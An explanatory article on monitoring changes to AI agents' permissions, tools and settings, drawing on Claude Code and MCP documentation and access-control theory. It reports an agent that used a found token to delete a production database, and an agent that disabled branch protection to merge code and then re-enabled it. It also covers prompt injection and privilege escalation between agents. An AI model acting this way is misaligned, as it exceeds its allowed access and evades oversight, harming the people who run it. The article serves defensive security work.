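# How to classify and monitor changes to an AI agent's permissions, tools and configuration

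## What determines what an AI agent can do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a request, calls a tool, receives the result and continues until it has finished the task. A tool is a function that lets the model act outside itself, for example by reading a file or sending an email. Without tools, a model can only write text. In that case, it usually lists the steps and the user carries them out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

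The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions, offers it tools, checks permissions and carries out the model's tool calls. Anthropic describes its programming agent this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." What an agent can do therefore depends both on how capable its model is and on stored settings, which people can edit at any time.

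These settings matter more as agents begin to keep the same workspace from one task to the next. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from agents that make one-off tool calls to agents that work in a lasting workspace of files, terminals, logs, permissions and reusable procedures. In such a workspace, a permission granted for today's task may still be in effect next month.

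### The path of one tool call

Imagine an AI support agent at an online shop. It reads customers' tickets and a customer database, then drafts replies. A staff member reads each draft and sends it. A customer writes that a parcel has not arrived.

The harness first assembles the text the model will read: standing instructions ("be polite, never promise a refund"), the ticket, and the tool definitions. A tool definition gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its input. The model usually has no other information about the tool. Some harnesses hold back part of this text to save space. By default, Claude Code gives the model only the names of tools from outside servers and loads a full definition on demand, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

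The model then writes a request, for example to look up customer 4417. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness now decides what to do with the request, and Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code does so:

1. Hooks run first. A hook is a script that someone has attached to a fixed point in the loop, and it can refuse the call.
2. Deny rules come next. If one matches, the harness refuses the call, even in the most permissive mode and even if a hook approved it.
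3. Ask rules send a matching call to a person.
4. The permission mode settles many of the remaining calls. The "bypass" mode approves nearly everything that gets this far, while the default mode leaves the decision to the next step.
5. Allow rules approve the calls they match.
6. Whatever is left goes to a person, or to a program that answers in a person's place.

Because of this order, a deny rule overrides every allow rule, however specific. In an example from Anthropic, a rule that denies all commands of Amazon's cloud tool also blocks the one listing command that another rule allows. A list of allowed tools also doesn't show what an agent can do unless the reader knows the mode. If a developer allows only the file-reading tool but starts the agent in bypass mode, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands, because the mode approves those calls before the harness checks the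 allow rules.

Suppose an allow rule at the shop covers reading tickets, but every database query needs approval from a member of staff. She approves this one, and the harness runs the tool with a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies the caller to another system. The database then checks the account's permissions. Its administrator has allowed this account to read the customer, order and payment tables but not to write to them. The result goes back to the model as text, and the loop continues.

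The harness checks the request, and the database checks the account. The harness can check only what appears in the request. Anthropic warns that a rule against writing to a folder blocks Claude Code's file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but a script that the agent runs can still open files there. Blocking the script requires a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on running programs. Anthropic says the standing instructions shape what the model tries to do but "don't change what Claude Code allows". The shop's instruction about refunds is a request to the model, and no software enforces it.

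### Tools from other programs

Many tools belong to separate programs, often written and run by other organisations. Agents commonly connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its main developer kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

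Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in MCP. The host is the application the user runs, in this case the harness. It creates a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The server provides the tools. The host handles consent and security policy, and the design prevents servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers.

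The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. When the model selects a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says a person "should" always be able to refuse a call, but does not require it. An application can therefore follow the standard whether it asks for approval before every call or never asks.

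A server's list of tools can change while an agent is running. The server can then send a notice, but the notice doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, clients get these notices only if they opt in, according to the change log from Model Context Protocol (2026). Each list now also comes with a hint about how long the client may treat it as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

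Clients also differ in how they handle a notice. According to Anthropic, Claude Code updates its tools without disconnecting. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complain in a forum thread called *MCP* that it ignores the notices during a session. A forum complaint is weak evidence of how Cursor behaves today, but it illustrates how the same server update can reach one agent within seconds and another only after a restart.

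### Where the settings are and who can edit them

The table below describes Claude Code as of 2026, because Anthropic documents its settings in unusual detail. Other harnesses may store the same kinds of state in different places and load edits at different times. "Project members" are people who can commit files to the shared code repository where the agent works.

| State | Where it is | Who can normally edit it | When an edit takes effect |
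|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Settings files for the organisation, user, project and local copy | Administrators, the user, project members | At once, from the next tool call |
| Permission mode | A default in the settings files; the current mode in the running session | The user; administrators can disable some modes | A switch during a session: at once. A new default: next session |
| Tool servers | Configuration files for the organisation, user and project | Administrators, the user, project members; the server's operator controls the tools behind the name | New tools from a connected server: on a notice, or at the next fetch of the list |
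| Credentials | The user's stored logins and helper scripts; the rights behind them sit with the issuing service | The user; the issuing service's administrator | Helper scripts: at once. Rights: when the issuing service applies the change |
| Instruction files and memory | Text files for the organisation, user and project; a memory folder | Administrators, the user, project members; the agent writes its own memory | Mostly next session; files in subfolders load when the agent first works there |
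| Skills and plugins | Folders for the user and project; packages from online catalogues | The user, project members, plugin publishers | Skill text: when the agent next loads it. Plugins: after a reload |
| Hooks | Settings files and plugins | Administrators, the user, project members, plugin publishers | Normally at once |
| Sandbox and network limits | Settings files | Administrators, the user, project members | At once, like most settings |
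| Model | A settings key or a command | The user, from a list that administrators can restrict | Settings key: next start. Command: at once |
| Logging | Variables and a retention period in the settings files | Administrators, the user | Retention: next start. For the variables, a restart is the safe assumption |

Skills are written procedures that the agent loads when a task needs them, and plugins are packages that can bundle skills, hooks and tool servers. The memory in the fifth row is a set of notes the agent writes for itself from users' corrections. Anthropic describes both memory and instruction files as context that the model reads and that cannot block anything.

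Several files can configure the same Claude Code setting. For most settings that take a single value, Claude Code uses the organisation's value if there is one, otherwise the local copy's, then the project's, then the user's. It combines permission rules from all the files, so one file isn't enough to work out the agent's effective permissions, meaning what the running system allows.

Some restrictions on who may edit what exist because a project's files can come from strangers. Claude Code ignores automatic mode when it is set in a project's settings file, so that a downloaded repository cannot turn it on. Anthropic explains that a freshly cloned repository also cannot approve its own tool servers, which stay pending until the user has trusted the folder.

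The harness's records are least reliable for credentials. When a user removes a remote tool server, Claude Code deletes the stored token but does not revoke it at the service that issued it, so any copy elsewhere would work until it expired or someone revoked it. A settings file can also show the sandbox for shell commands as enabled when it isn't running. The sandbox is off by default, and if a user turns it on but it cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless another setting tells it to stop.

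### Change events, actions and model updates

A change event is a recorded change to an agent's permissions, tools or configuration. An action is something the agent does with them, such as when the support agent queries the customer database. If an employee connects a second database, that is a change event, even if the agent never queries it.

A user can approve an action and change an agent's permissions with one keystroke. When Claude Code asks whether it may run a shell command, one of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". Choosing it approves the command and saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. A log of actions alone would show the approved command but not the rule.

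A model update gives the agent a new version of the model, which may use the same tools more skilfully or for different ends, while the permission rules stay the same. The choice of model is a setting, so a change event occurs when an employee points the agent at another model, not when a developer trains a new one.

The separation is incomplete because some permission modes depend on the model. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews many actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. If a program built on Claude Code switches a session to a model that automatic mode does not support, the session returns to the default mode and stays there even after the program switches the model back.

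An update to the harness can have the opposite effect. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions in Claude Code start in automatic mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless something else sets the mode. Previously, only some plans had this default. If a company on one of the other plans had never chosen a mode, a routine software update could switch it from asking to automatic without anyone there editing a setting. Claude Code shows a notice the first time.

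### Five changes to the support agent

The shop's support agent now goes through five changes, lettered A to E.

(A) The agent gains a tool that sends email. An employee connects a mail server and stores a token for the shop's support address. Until now, only staff could send a reply. The agent can now request to send one, but in its current mode a person must still approve the request.

(B) The outside firm that runs the ticket server deploys a new version under the same name. The shop's own files do not change. The harness can detect changes to the tool definitions by fetching the list again, but it cannot detect a change only to the code behind them this way, because the list stays the same.

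(C) The permission mode changes from asking to automatic. The agent has the same tools and credentials, but a member of staff no longer has to approve its database queries. A classifier reviews its actions instead.

(D) An employee changes the address in the logging settings, so the agent's logs go to a different place. The agent can do the same things as before, but whoever was reading the logs at the old address no longer sees what it does.

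(E) The database administrator withdraws the agent account's right to read the payment table. The query tool is still on the tool list and in the permission rules, but a query that touches payments now returns an error. The harness would normally pass this error to the model so that it can try something else.

An employee who monitored only the shop's settings files would notice A and D. She would notice C if a colleague changed the stored default, but not if he switched a running session with a keystroke. B and E happen in other systems, so she would need to hear about them from the firm that runs the ticket server and from the database administrator, or have a way to check for herself.

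## Why a change can matter before it has any effect

When an employee at the shop connects the mail server, no customer gets an email. The support agent may not use the new tool for weeks. So why should anyone check the connection on the day she makes it, instead of waiting to see what the agent sends? The case for checking has four premises:

1. Stored state fixes what an agent can do at the moment it acts.
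2. That state persists, so one change governs many later actions and sometimes many agents.
3. Some actions are too fast, or too hard to undo, for a check made when they happen.
4. Changes are rarer than actions and easier to read.

If these premises are true, changes deserve their own monitoring, in addition to that of actions. There is at least one good objection to each premise, and some of the premises hold only in a weaker form.

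### Two agents with the same record

Suppose a company runs two coding agents with the same model and instructions. This morning they fixed the same bugs with the same commands, and their logs are identical. But one of them can also read a file that contains a key to the live database that customers depend on, though it has never used the key.

Someone who reads only the logs has no reason to treat the two agents differently. Suppose both are carelessly told to "clear out the old records". The agent with the key could delete the customers' records, while the other could at worst delete some test data. This difference began when someone saved the key, but it would appear in the logs only once the agent used the key.

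The key makes a serious accident possible, even though an unused permission harms nobody. If the company removes the key tonight, it will have lost nothing, but it can do that only if someone knows the key is there.

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential failed. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nobody at PocketOS knew it could delete data.

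The hosting company, Railway, agrees that the token was too powerful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the token gave access to everything in the account. He and Crane disagree about whether there was an alternative. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the problem existed from the day Crane created the token. To find it, a reviewer would have had to check what the token allowed, because its purpose, managing domains, didn't show how much access it had.

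### Dormant, harmless and authorised

People easily confuse dormant, harmless and authorised changes. A change is dormant if no action has used it yet, harmless if nothing it makes possible could do serious damage, and authorised if someone entitled to approve it has done so. A change can be any one of these without being the others, as the PocketOS token and three invented changes at the shop show.

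| Change | Dormant? | Harmless? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PocketOS token's power to delete volumes, before the deletion | Yes | No | Doubtful: Crane created the token without knowing about this power |
| The support agent gains an email tool, on the first day | Yes | No: nobody can recall a wrong email | Yes, if the employee was entitled to connect it |
| An employee removes a tool the agent has never used, without asking anyone | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
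| A manager turns off approval for database queries, and the agent runs one | No | Depends on what the queries can reach | Yes |

Logs can show whether a change is dormant, but not whether it is harmless, because that depends on situations that may not have come up yet. Authorisation only means that someone decided to allow a change, and people can approve a change they have misunderstood. An alarm that only covered unapproved changes might well have missed the PocketOS token, since the founder created it himself.

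### Changes outside the agent's settings

Some evidence suggests that stored settings matter as much as the first premise requires. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment in which the same agent platform scored differently depending on its configuration, and the gaps were wider than those between entire classes of agent. Sandboxing alone cut the remaining risk by a factor of roughly 2.6. Risk scores don't count incidents, but a buyer who approves one configuration still knows little about the risk of running another.

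Some dangerous changes leave the agent's own settings untouched. When critics suggested that PocketOS had given its agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to a report by the Australian Computer Society (ACS). By his account, the agent already had the right to read files, and one of them happened to contain a powerful token.

The premise still holds if "stored state" includes tokens, files and accounts in other systems, but then nobody can see all of that state from one place. For example, Railway knew what the token could do, while PocketOS had the file that contained it.

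Other changes are even harder to detect. Suppose a colleague at the shop copies real customers' addresses into a test table that the agent is allowed to edit. The agent has the same tools, permissions and credentials as yesterday, but a mistake would now do far more harm. A record of permission changes would not show this, so the shop would have to monitor the data or the agent's actions, or regularly review what the agent's old permissions now let it reach.

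### One change, many later actions

A permission rule usually stays in force until someone removes it, as with the rules that Claude Code saves when a user chooses not to be asked again. A change can also spread from one agent to others. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that researchers used a single edit permission to exploit a weakness in Google's AI platform, through which one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

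Operators of ordinary software have long treated changes as a main cause of problems. The *Introduction* to Google's book on running large online services attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. An outage is different from an agent misusing a permission, so this figure is evidence only by analogy that changes to an agent are risky.

How long a change lasts matters, and not every change persists. Some credentials expire on their own, and Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents to Railway through its MCP server, where tokens are short-lived.

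Say an agent takes 500 actions a day and has just received a new permission. On each action there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it misuses the permission. In 30 days it takes 15,000 actions, so the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^15,000 ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

The chance is 30% if someone notices the change and reverses it after a week, and 5% if they do so after one day. These figures depend heavily on the rate of 1 in 10,000, which is made up. At a rate of one in a million, the chance over 30 days would be about 1.5%.

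The formula also assumes that actions are independent, so misusing the permission on one action doesn't change the probability of misusing it on the next. This is unlikely to be true of real agents, because the same model reads the same instructions each time. A bad instruction that causes one misuse will probably cause more.

Suppose instead that the agent misuses the permission on 1 action in 100 while a bad instruction is in force, and never otherwise. In one version, each day has a separate 1 in 100 chance of a bad instruction that lasts for that day. In another, there is a single 1 in 100 chance that a bad instruction is in force for the whole month. In both versions, the average rate of misuse is still 1 in 10,000.

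| Cause of misuse | Chance of any misuse in 30 days | Average number of misuses | Average number in months with any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance on each action | 78% | 1.5 | About 2 |
| Bad instruction, one day at a time | 26% | 1.5 | About 6 |
| Bad instruction for the whole month | 1% | 1.5 | 150 |

When the average rate of misuse stays the same, a shared cause makes a month with any misuse less likely, because the misuses bunch together in fewer months, but those months are much worse. If the bad instruction adds to the ordinary rate instead, the chance of any misuse in a month goes up. For example, a 10% chance of an instruction that makes misuse nearly certain would raise it from 78% to about 80%.

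A shared cause also affects what is worth monitoring. In the last row, one instruction leads to 150 misuses, and removing it after a day prevents about 145 of them. But someone watching the agent's actions would also have a good chance of noticing the problem, since five misuses a day are easier to spot than one or two a month. How much harm she could still prevent depends on how bad the first few misuses are.

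### Why not watch only the actions?

An agent can do harm only through its actions. If a monitor correctly judged every action before it ran, there would be no safety reason to monitor changes as well. Real monitors fall short of this in several ways, though speed is a weaker reason to monitor changes than it first appears.

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a person reading an alert afterwards to stop it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that organisations often take hours or days to detect and respond to incidents with agents. But a deny rule or a confirmation step could have stopped the deletion however quickly the agent worked. The third premise is therefore true of human checks and of alarms that go off after the action, but much less true of automatic checks before it.

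Another weakness of automatic checks is that stored settings decide which actions they cover. Cursor uses a classifier to allow or block its agent's actions, but only a small share of them reach it, because lists of allowed commands and sandboxing already cover many of the others. If someone adds a command to the allowed list, the classifier may never check that command again. The classifier is also not perfectly consistent. Cursor's developers tested the same cases repeatedly, looked for decisions that flipped between allow and block, and tightened the classifier where they found them.

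Records of actions also have gaps. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action their agents take. At the shop, the employee who redirects the agent's logs could leave the person watching its actions with no logs to check. Monitoring an agent's actions therefore requires monitoring at least the changes that can weaken that oversight.

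Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures give some support to monitoring only actions, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. The figures also rely on a model's classification of the calls, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so a support agent that sends email could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

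Anthropic also found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring in place of approving each step. That may work well for a long programming task, but interrupting the agent doesn't help much once it has sent an email.

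Another remedy is to make actions reversible. When the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. With the delay in place, PocketOS could have recovered its data even if nobody had noticed the token. Railway eventually restored the data from its own backups, within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. By then, Crane's business had been disrupted for about 30 hours.

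Delayed deletion takes little effort and works even when every other check has failed, so for deletion it may be a better use of effort than reviewing changes. But no such remedy exists for a leaked customer list, and often none exists for a payment.

### Access the agent already had

Figures published in December 2026 by the security company Pluto Security raise a more practical doubt about monitoring changes. Pluto examined AI conversations in organisations it monitors and rated 74,037 findings from September and October as medium risk or higher (Zorz, 2026, *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker*). In 55% of these findings, an agent had used tools it legitimately had in ways that put data or systems at risk. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to redirect the agent, accounted for under 1%.

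If most risky behaviour needs no new access, a company that reviews only changes could miss most of the risk. Pluto Security has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells a platform for controlling what employees build with AI. Its findings are also risk ratings, not confirmed harm. But the basic claim is plausible, and the PocketOS case fits it.

The figures don't show how long agents had held the permissions they misused, so they can't show how many findings would have been prevented by checking permissions when they were granted.

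Some of the misuse also consisted of changes to settings. In Zorz's main example, a developer asked an agent to merge some code, but the project's branch protection, a setting that restricts merges, blocked it. The agent switched the protection off, merged the code and switched the protection back on. A company would have needed a record of each change as it happened to detect this, because comparing its settings every evening would have shown no difference.

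Pluto also found that 94% of organisations with heavy agent use, defined as at least 1,000 sessions a month, had at least one session with permission prompts off. This is also a setting. A single session in a thousand could put an organisation in the 94%, so the figure doesn't show that running without prompts was common.

The vendor data are a good reason to review existing access before monitoring changes. Monitoring compares each new state with a baseline, the state someone has approved. If the company uses today's permissions as its baseline without reviewing them, a production key that an agent already holds will never show up as a change.

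### Whether people can keep up with the changes

The support agent takes thousands of actions a month, but its permission rules might change only a few times, so the fourth premise looks right for rules and modes. It is less certain for everything else, because outside firms update their tool servers, the agent adds notes to its own memory, and users save a new rule with a keystroke. How often these changes happen would have to be measured, but in a large company there could easily be more of them than anyone will read carefully.

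A short change can also be hard to understand. A reviewer at PocketOS could have read "New token for managing domains" in two seconds and learned nothing about production data. A new version of a tool server may contain thousands of changed lines that the shop never sees. Reading changes works only if software or people first pick out the ones that need attention.

Safety regulators outside AI have faced the same problem. Since 1992, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has had rules for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. Before a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, and who has to authorise it. The employer must also inspect equipment and investigate incidents, so reviewing changes doesn't replace watching how the plant runs.

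OSHA exempts "replacements in kind" from the procedure for changes, so the plant can swap a worn valve for another that meets the same design specification without a review. The exemption is harder to apply to an agent's tools, because an update like the one to the shop's ticket server can look like a replacement in kind when it isn't.

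## Who can end up with which permission

The PocketOS agent was allowed to read a file containing a token, and that token gave it the right to delete the company's data. A list of an agent's current permissions therefore leaves out any others the agent could gain by using them. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the early 1970s, when many people shared one computer and each needed to know who could end up with access to their files. Their results show which changes need the closest monitoring, and several agent systems from 2026 build on those results.

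### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, which is anything that can act, such as a user, a program or an agent. Each column stands for an object, such as a file or a database, and a subject can also be an object. A cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Part of the online shop's matrix might look like this, before the administrator withdraws access to payments:

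| | Customer table | Payment table | Ticket folder | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | owner | owner | | |
| Employee | read | | owner | control |
| Support agent | read | read | read* | |

Some of these rights let their holder change the matrix. The owner of an object can add any right in that object's column, so the administrator can let anyone read the payment table. A subject with control over another can remove rights from that subject's row. The asterisk marks what Lampson calls the copy flag, which lets the support agent pass on its right to read tickets and decide whether the recipient may pass it on again. Lampson added the flag because otherwise nobody could stop an "undebugged" subordinate program from giving access away, which is also a worry for people who run agents.

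### Commands and the safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned the study of how a matrix can change into mathematics. In their formal model, the matrix changes only through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it runs a fixed sequence of steps, each of which is one of six primitive operations:

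- enter a right into a cell, or delete one from it;
- create a subject, or destroy one;
- create an object, or destroy one.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give a small example with two rights, "own" and "read". Anyone can create a file and thereby own it. One command lets a subject x allow another subject x′ to read a file y:

    if own in (x, y) and read in (x, y)
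    then enter read into (x′, y)

Suppose Alice owns a file and nobody yet has the right to read anything. A user can grant the right to read a file only if they own the file and can already read it, so nobody can ever gain that right. If an administrator deletes the second condition, so that ownership is enough, Alice can use a single command to let anyone read her file, including herself. The administrator has made this possible without changing any cell of the access matrix.

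Harrison and colleagues call a system "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it. A system can be unsafe in this narrow, technical sense without anything being wrong, since people need to be able to share files.

The test considers every possible order of commands and ignores what the subjects are likely to do. This suits agents, because nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave. But the test would be useless if it included an administrator who can grant everything. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing from the matrix anyone the tester trusts not to grant the right. At the shop, that would mean removing the administrator and keeping the agents. It's less clear whether to remove an employee who approves an agent's requests without reading them.

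### Why no algorithm can answer it for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. They showed that an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells that each hold one symbol. The machine has a fixed number of possible states and a head positioned at one cell. At each step, a table of rules determines the new symbol, the new state and whether the head moves left or right, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

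A matrix can store the tape by using a subject for each cell and a right for each symbol and each state. Each subject has a right to itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and the subject under the head also has one that represents the machine's state. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order, and the last one has a right called "end".

Suppose the machine is in state q, and its head is at the second of four cells, which holds the symbol X. The rule for this situation is to write Y, switch to state p and move left. The matching command checks that the first subject owns the second and that the second has the rights q and X. It then changes the subjects' rights to themselves as follows:

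| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | X, q | Y | Z, end |
| After | W, p | Y | Y | Z, end |

If the head moves beyond the last cell, another command creates a new subject. In this way the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine, and the right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system would therefore also decide which Turing machines reach their final state, which no algorithm can do. This result still holds, although Tripunitara and Li found and repaired two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper.

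The result rules out a single method for deciding safety in all systems, but a particular set of commands may be easy to analyse. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that people often misread the result as saying that safety is never decidable. The table combines cases from Harrison and colleagues with others that Matt Bishop summarises in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

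| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command has one primitive operation | Yes |
| No command creates a subject or object | Yes, but probably too slowly for large systems |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests for only one right | Yes |
| New subjects never have more rights than their creator, and types of subject cannot create each other in a circle (shown for one family of systems) | Yes |

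Some of these restrictions are too strict for real use. For example, if each command could perform only one operation, a program could not create a file and become its owner in the same step. The last row is the most relevant to agents that start other agents. A harness would break that row's condition about circles if coding agents could start review agents and review agents could start coding agents.

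### Two agents and a credential store

The take-grant model avoids the problem by fixing the commands in advance. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Besides ordinary rights such as "read", there are two special ones, "take" and "grant". Subjects can change the graph in four ways:

- **Take:** a subject with the take right over a node can acquire any right that node has.
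- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over a node can give it any right the subject has.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it has.

For these rules, *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a test whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

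Suppose the shop adds a billing agent, which can fetch credentials from a store. One of these allows its holder to write to the payment database. The support agent has no access to the store. An employee wants it to be able to hand work to the billing agent, so she gives it the grant right over that agent. The graph now has three arrows:

- support agent → billing agent: grant
- billing agent → credential store: take
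- credential store → payment database: write

It looks as if the new arrow can only benefit the billing agent, because the support agent can give it things but not take anything from it. Yet the support agent can end up with write access in five steps, adapted from an example by Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*:

1. The support agent creates a shared folder and has the take and grant rights over it.
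2. The support agent gives the billing agent the grant right over the folder.
3. The billing agent takes the write right from the credential store.
4. The billing agent grants the write right to the folder.
5. The support agent takes the write right from the folder.

In practice, the billing agent might save a password in a folder that the support agent can read. The right to read a file containing a password or token is in effect a take right, and the PocketOS agent had such a right.

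When two subjects cooperate, rights can pass in either direction along a take or grant arrow. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the direction of a new connection between two agents which of them could gain rights. The direction does matter when one end is a passive object, because objects cannot act. If the billing agent had only the grant right over the credential store, it could put credentials in but not get them out.

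The fast test uses this difference by first grouping subjects that are directly connected by take or grant arrows, since any right that one member has can reach all the others. It then checks whether passive objects link these groups in a usable direction, and whether a group can reach a node that has the right in question. In this example, the answer was no before the employee added her arrow. It is now yes, because the two agents form one group and the billing agent can take from the store.

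If the employee removes the arrow after the support agent has completed step 2, the agents can still finish the transfer through the shared folder. Reversing a change may not remove the rights that spread while it was in effect, so whoever reverses it also has to look for those rights.

This doesn't mean the billing agent will cooperate. Snyder also worked out how to find the smallest number of subjects that must act for a transfer to succeed, which is two in this case. Needing two agents to go wrong before anything bad happens is less reassuring if both run on the same model and read the same misleading instructions.

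### Permission and authority

An agent can sometimes get what it wants without acquiring a new right. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Alice, who can read a file, and Bob, who cannot. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can learn everything in the file. He still lacks permission to read it, but he has the authority to. Permission covers what a subject may do directly, while authority also includes what it can bring about through others. Miller and Shapiro adapted this distinction from *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), in which Bishop and Snyder distinguish acquiring a right from acquiring only the information.

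Withdrawing the support agent's right to read the payment table narrowed its permissions. But if the billing agent still answers the support agent's questions about payments, the support agent's authority may have barely changed.

According to Miller and Shapiro, if you know only how permissions are arranged, you can reliably rule out some things a subject could eventually do, but you can only say "maybe" to the rest. If you also know how the programs behave, you can rule out more. For example, if the billing agent were an ordinary program that could only reply "paid" or "unpaid", the support agent could learn nothing else from it. Other replies are much harder to rule out when the billing agent is a language model, so the cautious answer, based on permissions alone, is usually the best available.

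How a program receives its inputs also affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, gives `cp` two file names. `cp` must be able to open any file the user might name, so it runs with access to all the user's files. The second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, gives `cat` two files that are already open, so `cat` could do the same job with access to nothing else.

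### The confused deputy

A program that acts for several parties can use one party's permission to carry out another's request. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's staff gave its compiler permission to write to any file in the compiler's own directory, so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

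The code for the debugging output was originally correct, but in Hardy's words, "it became wrong when we added home files license". The wider permission created a fault in code that nobody had changed. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation where the compiler wrote a file.

The compiler had authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, and it could not specify which one it was using. The shop's support agent is in a similar position because it acts on customers' requests with the shop's credentials. When an employee connects the email tool, the risk depends partly on who can influence what the agent writes and whom it writes to.

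Hardy's solution is to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but he can't give it one for the billing file because he doesn't have one. The shop could similarly give the agent, for each ticket, a credential that opens only that customer's records.

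### Which rights to watch most closely

A common safeguard prevents anyone from delegating more access than they have, so an agent can't start a helper with wider access than its own. The rule limits each grant separately, so a subject that receives rights from several givers can still end up with more access than any one of them. In the take-grant example, neither agent granted anything it didn't have, but the support agent still ended up with write access because the right came from elsewhere in the graph.

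Checking each grant separately is therefore not enough. The right to read a file adds one entry to the matrix, while a right to grant can lead to many more, some of them several steps later. The right to edit the policy can have even wider effects, since deleting one condition was enough to let Alice share a file that nobody had been able to read. An organisation with limited time should first review changes that let an agent create tokens, fetch stored credentials, connect tool servers, start other agents or write to the files that contain its rules.

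A right to change permissions can look like an ordinary right. For example, the records may show write access to a settings file the same way as write access to any other file, so a monitor needs a list of the files that contain policy. It also needs to react when someone grants such a right, even if no agent has used it yet, because the first use may already give agents further permissions. Software can automatically compare two versions of some policies, but the comparison is incomplete unless it includes the permissions agents could gain indirectly through these rights.

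### Blocking forbidden paths between agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which aims to stop confused deputy and related attacks. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what is allowed and the subjects it governs cannot grant exceptions.

In SEAgent, someone labels every tool, agent and database before the agents start. A tool's label specifies, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its effects are and whether its output comes from a trusted source. While the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to which others. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One policy blocks every path from an unverified agent to a tool rated above low sensitivity, however many other agents are in between.

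In a case study, an unverified search agent asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door. The search agent has no permission to use the lock, but it could still open the door through the trusted agent. SEAgent blocks the call because the path begins at the unverified agent.

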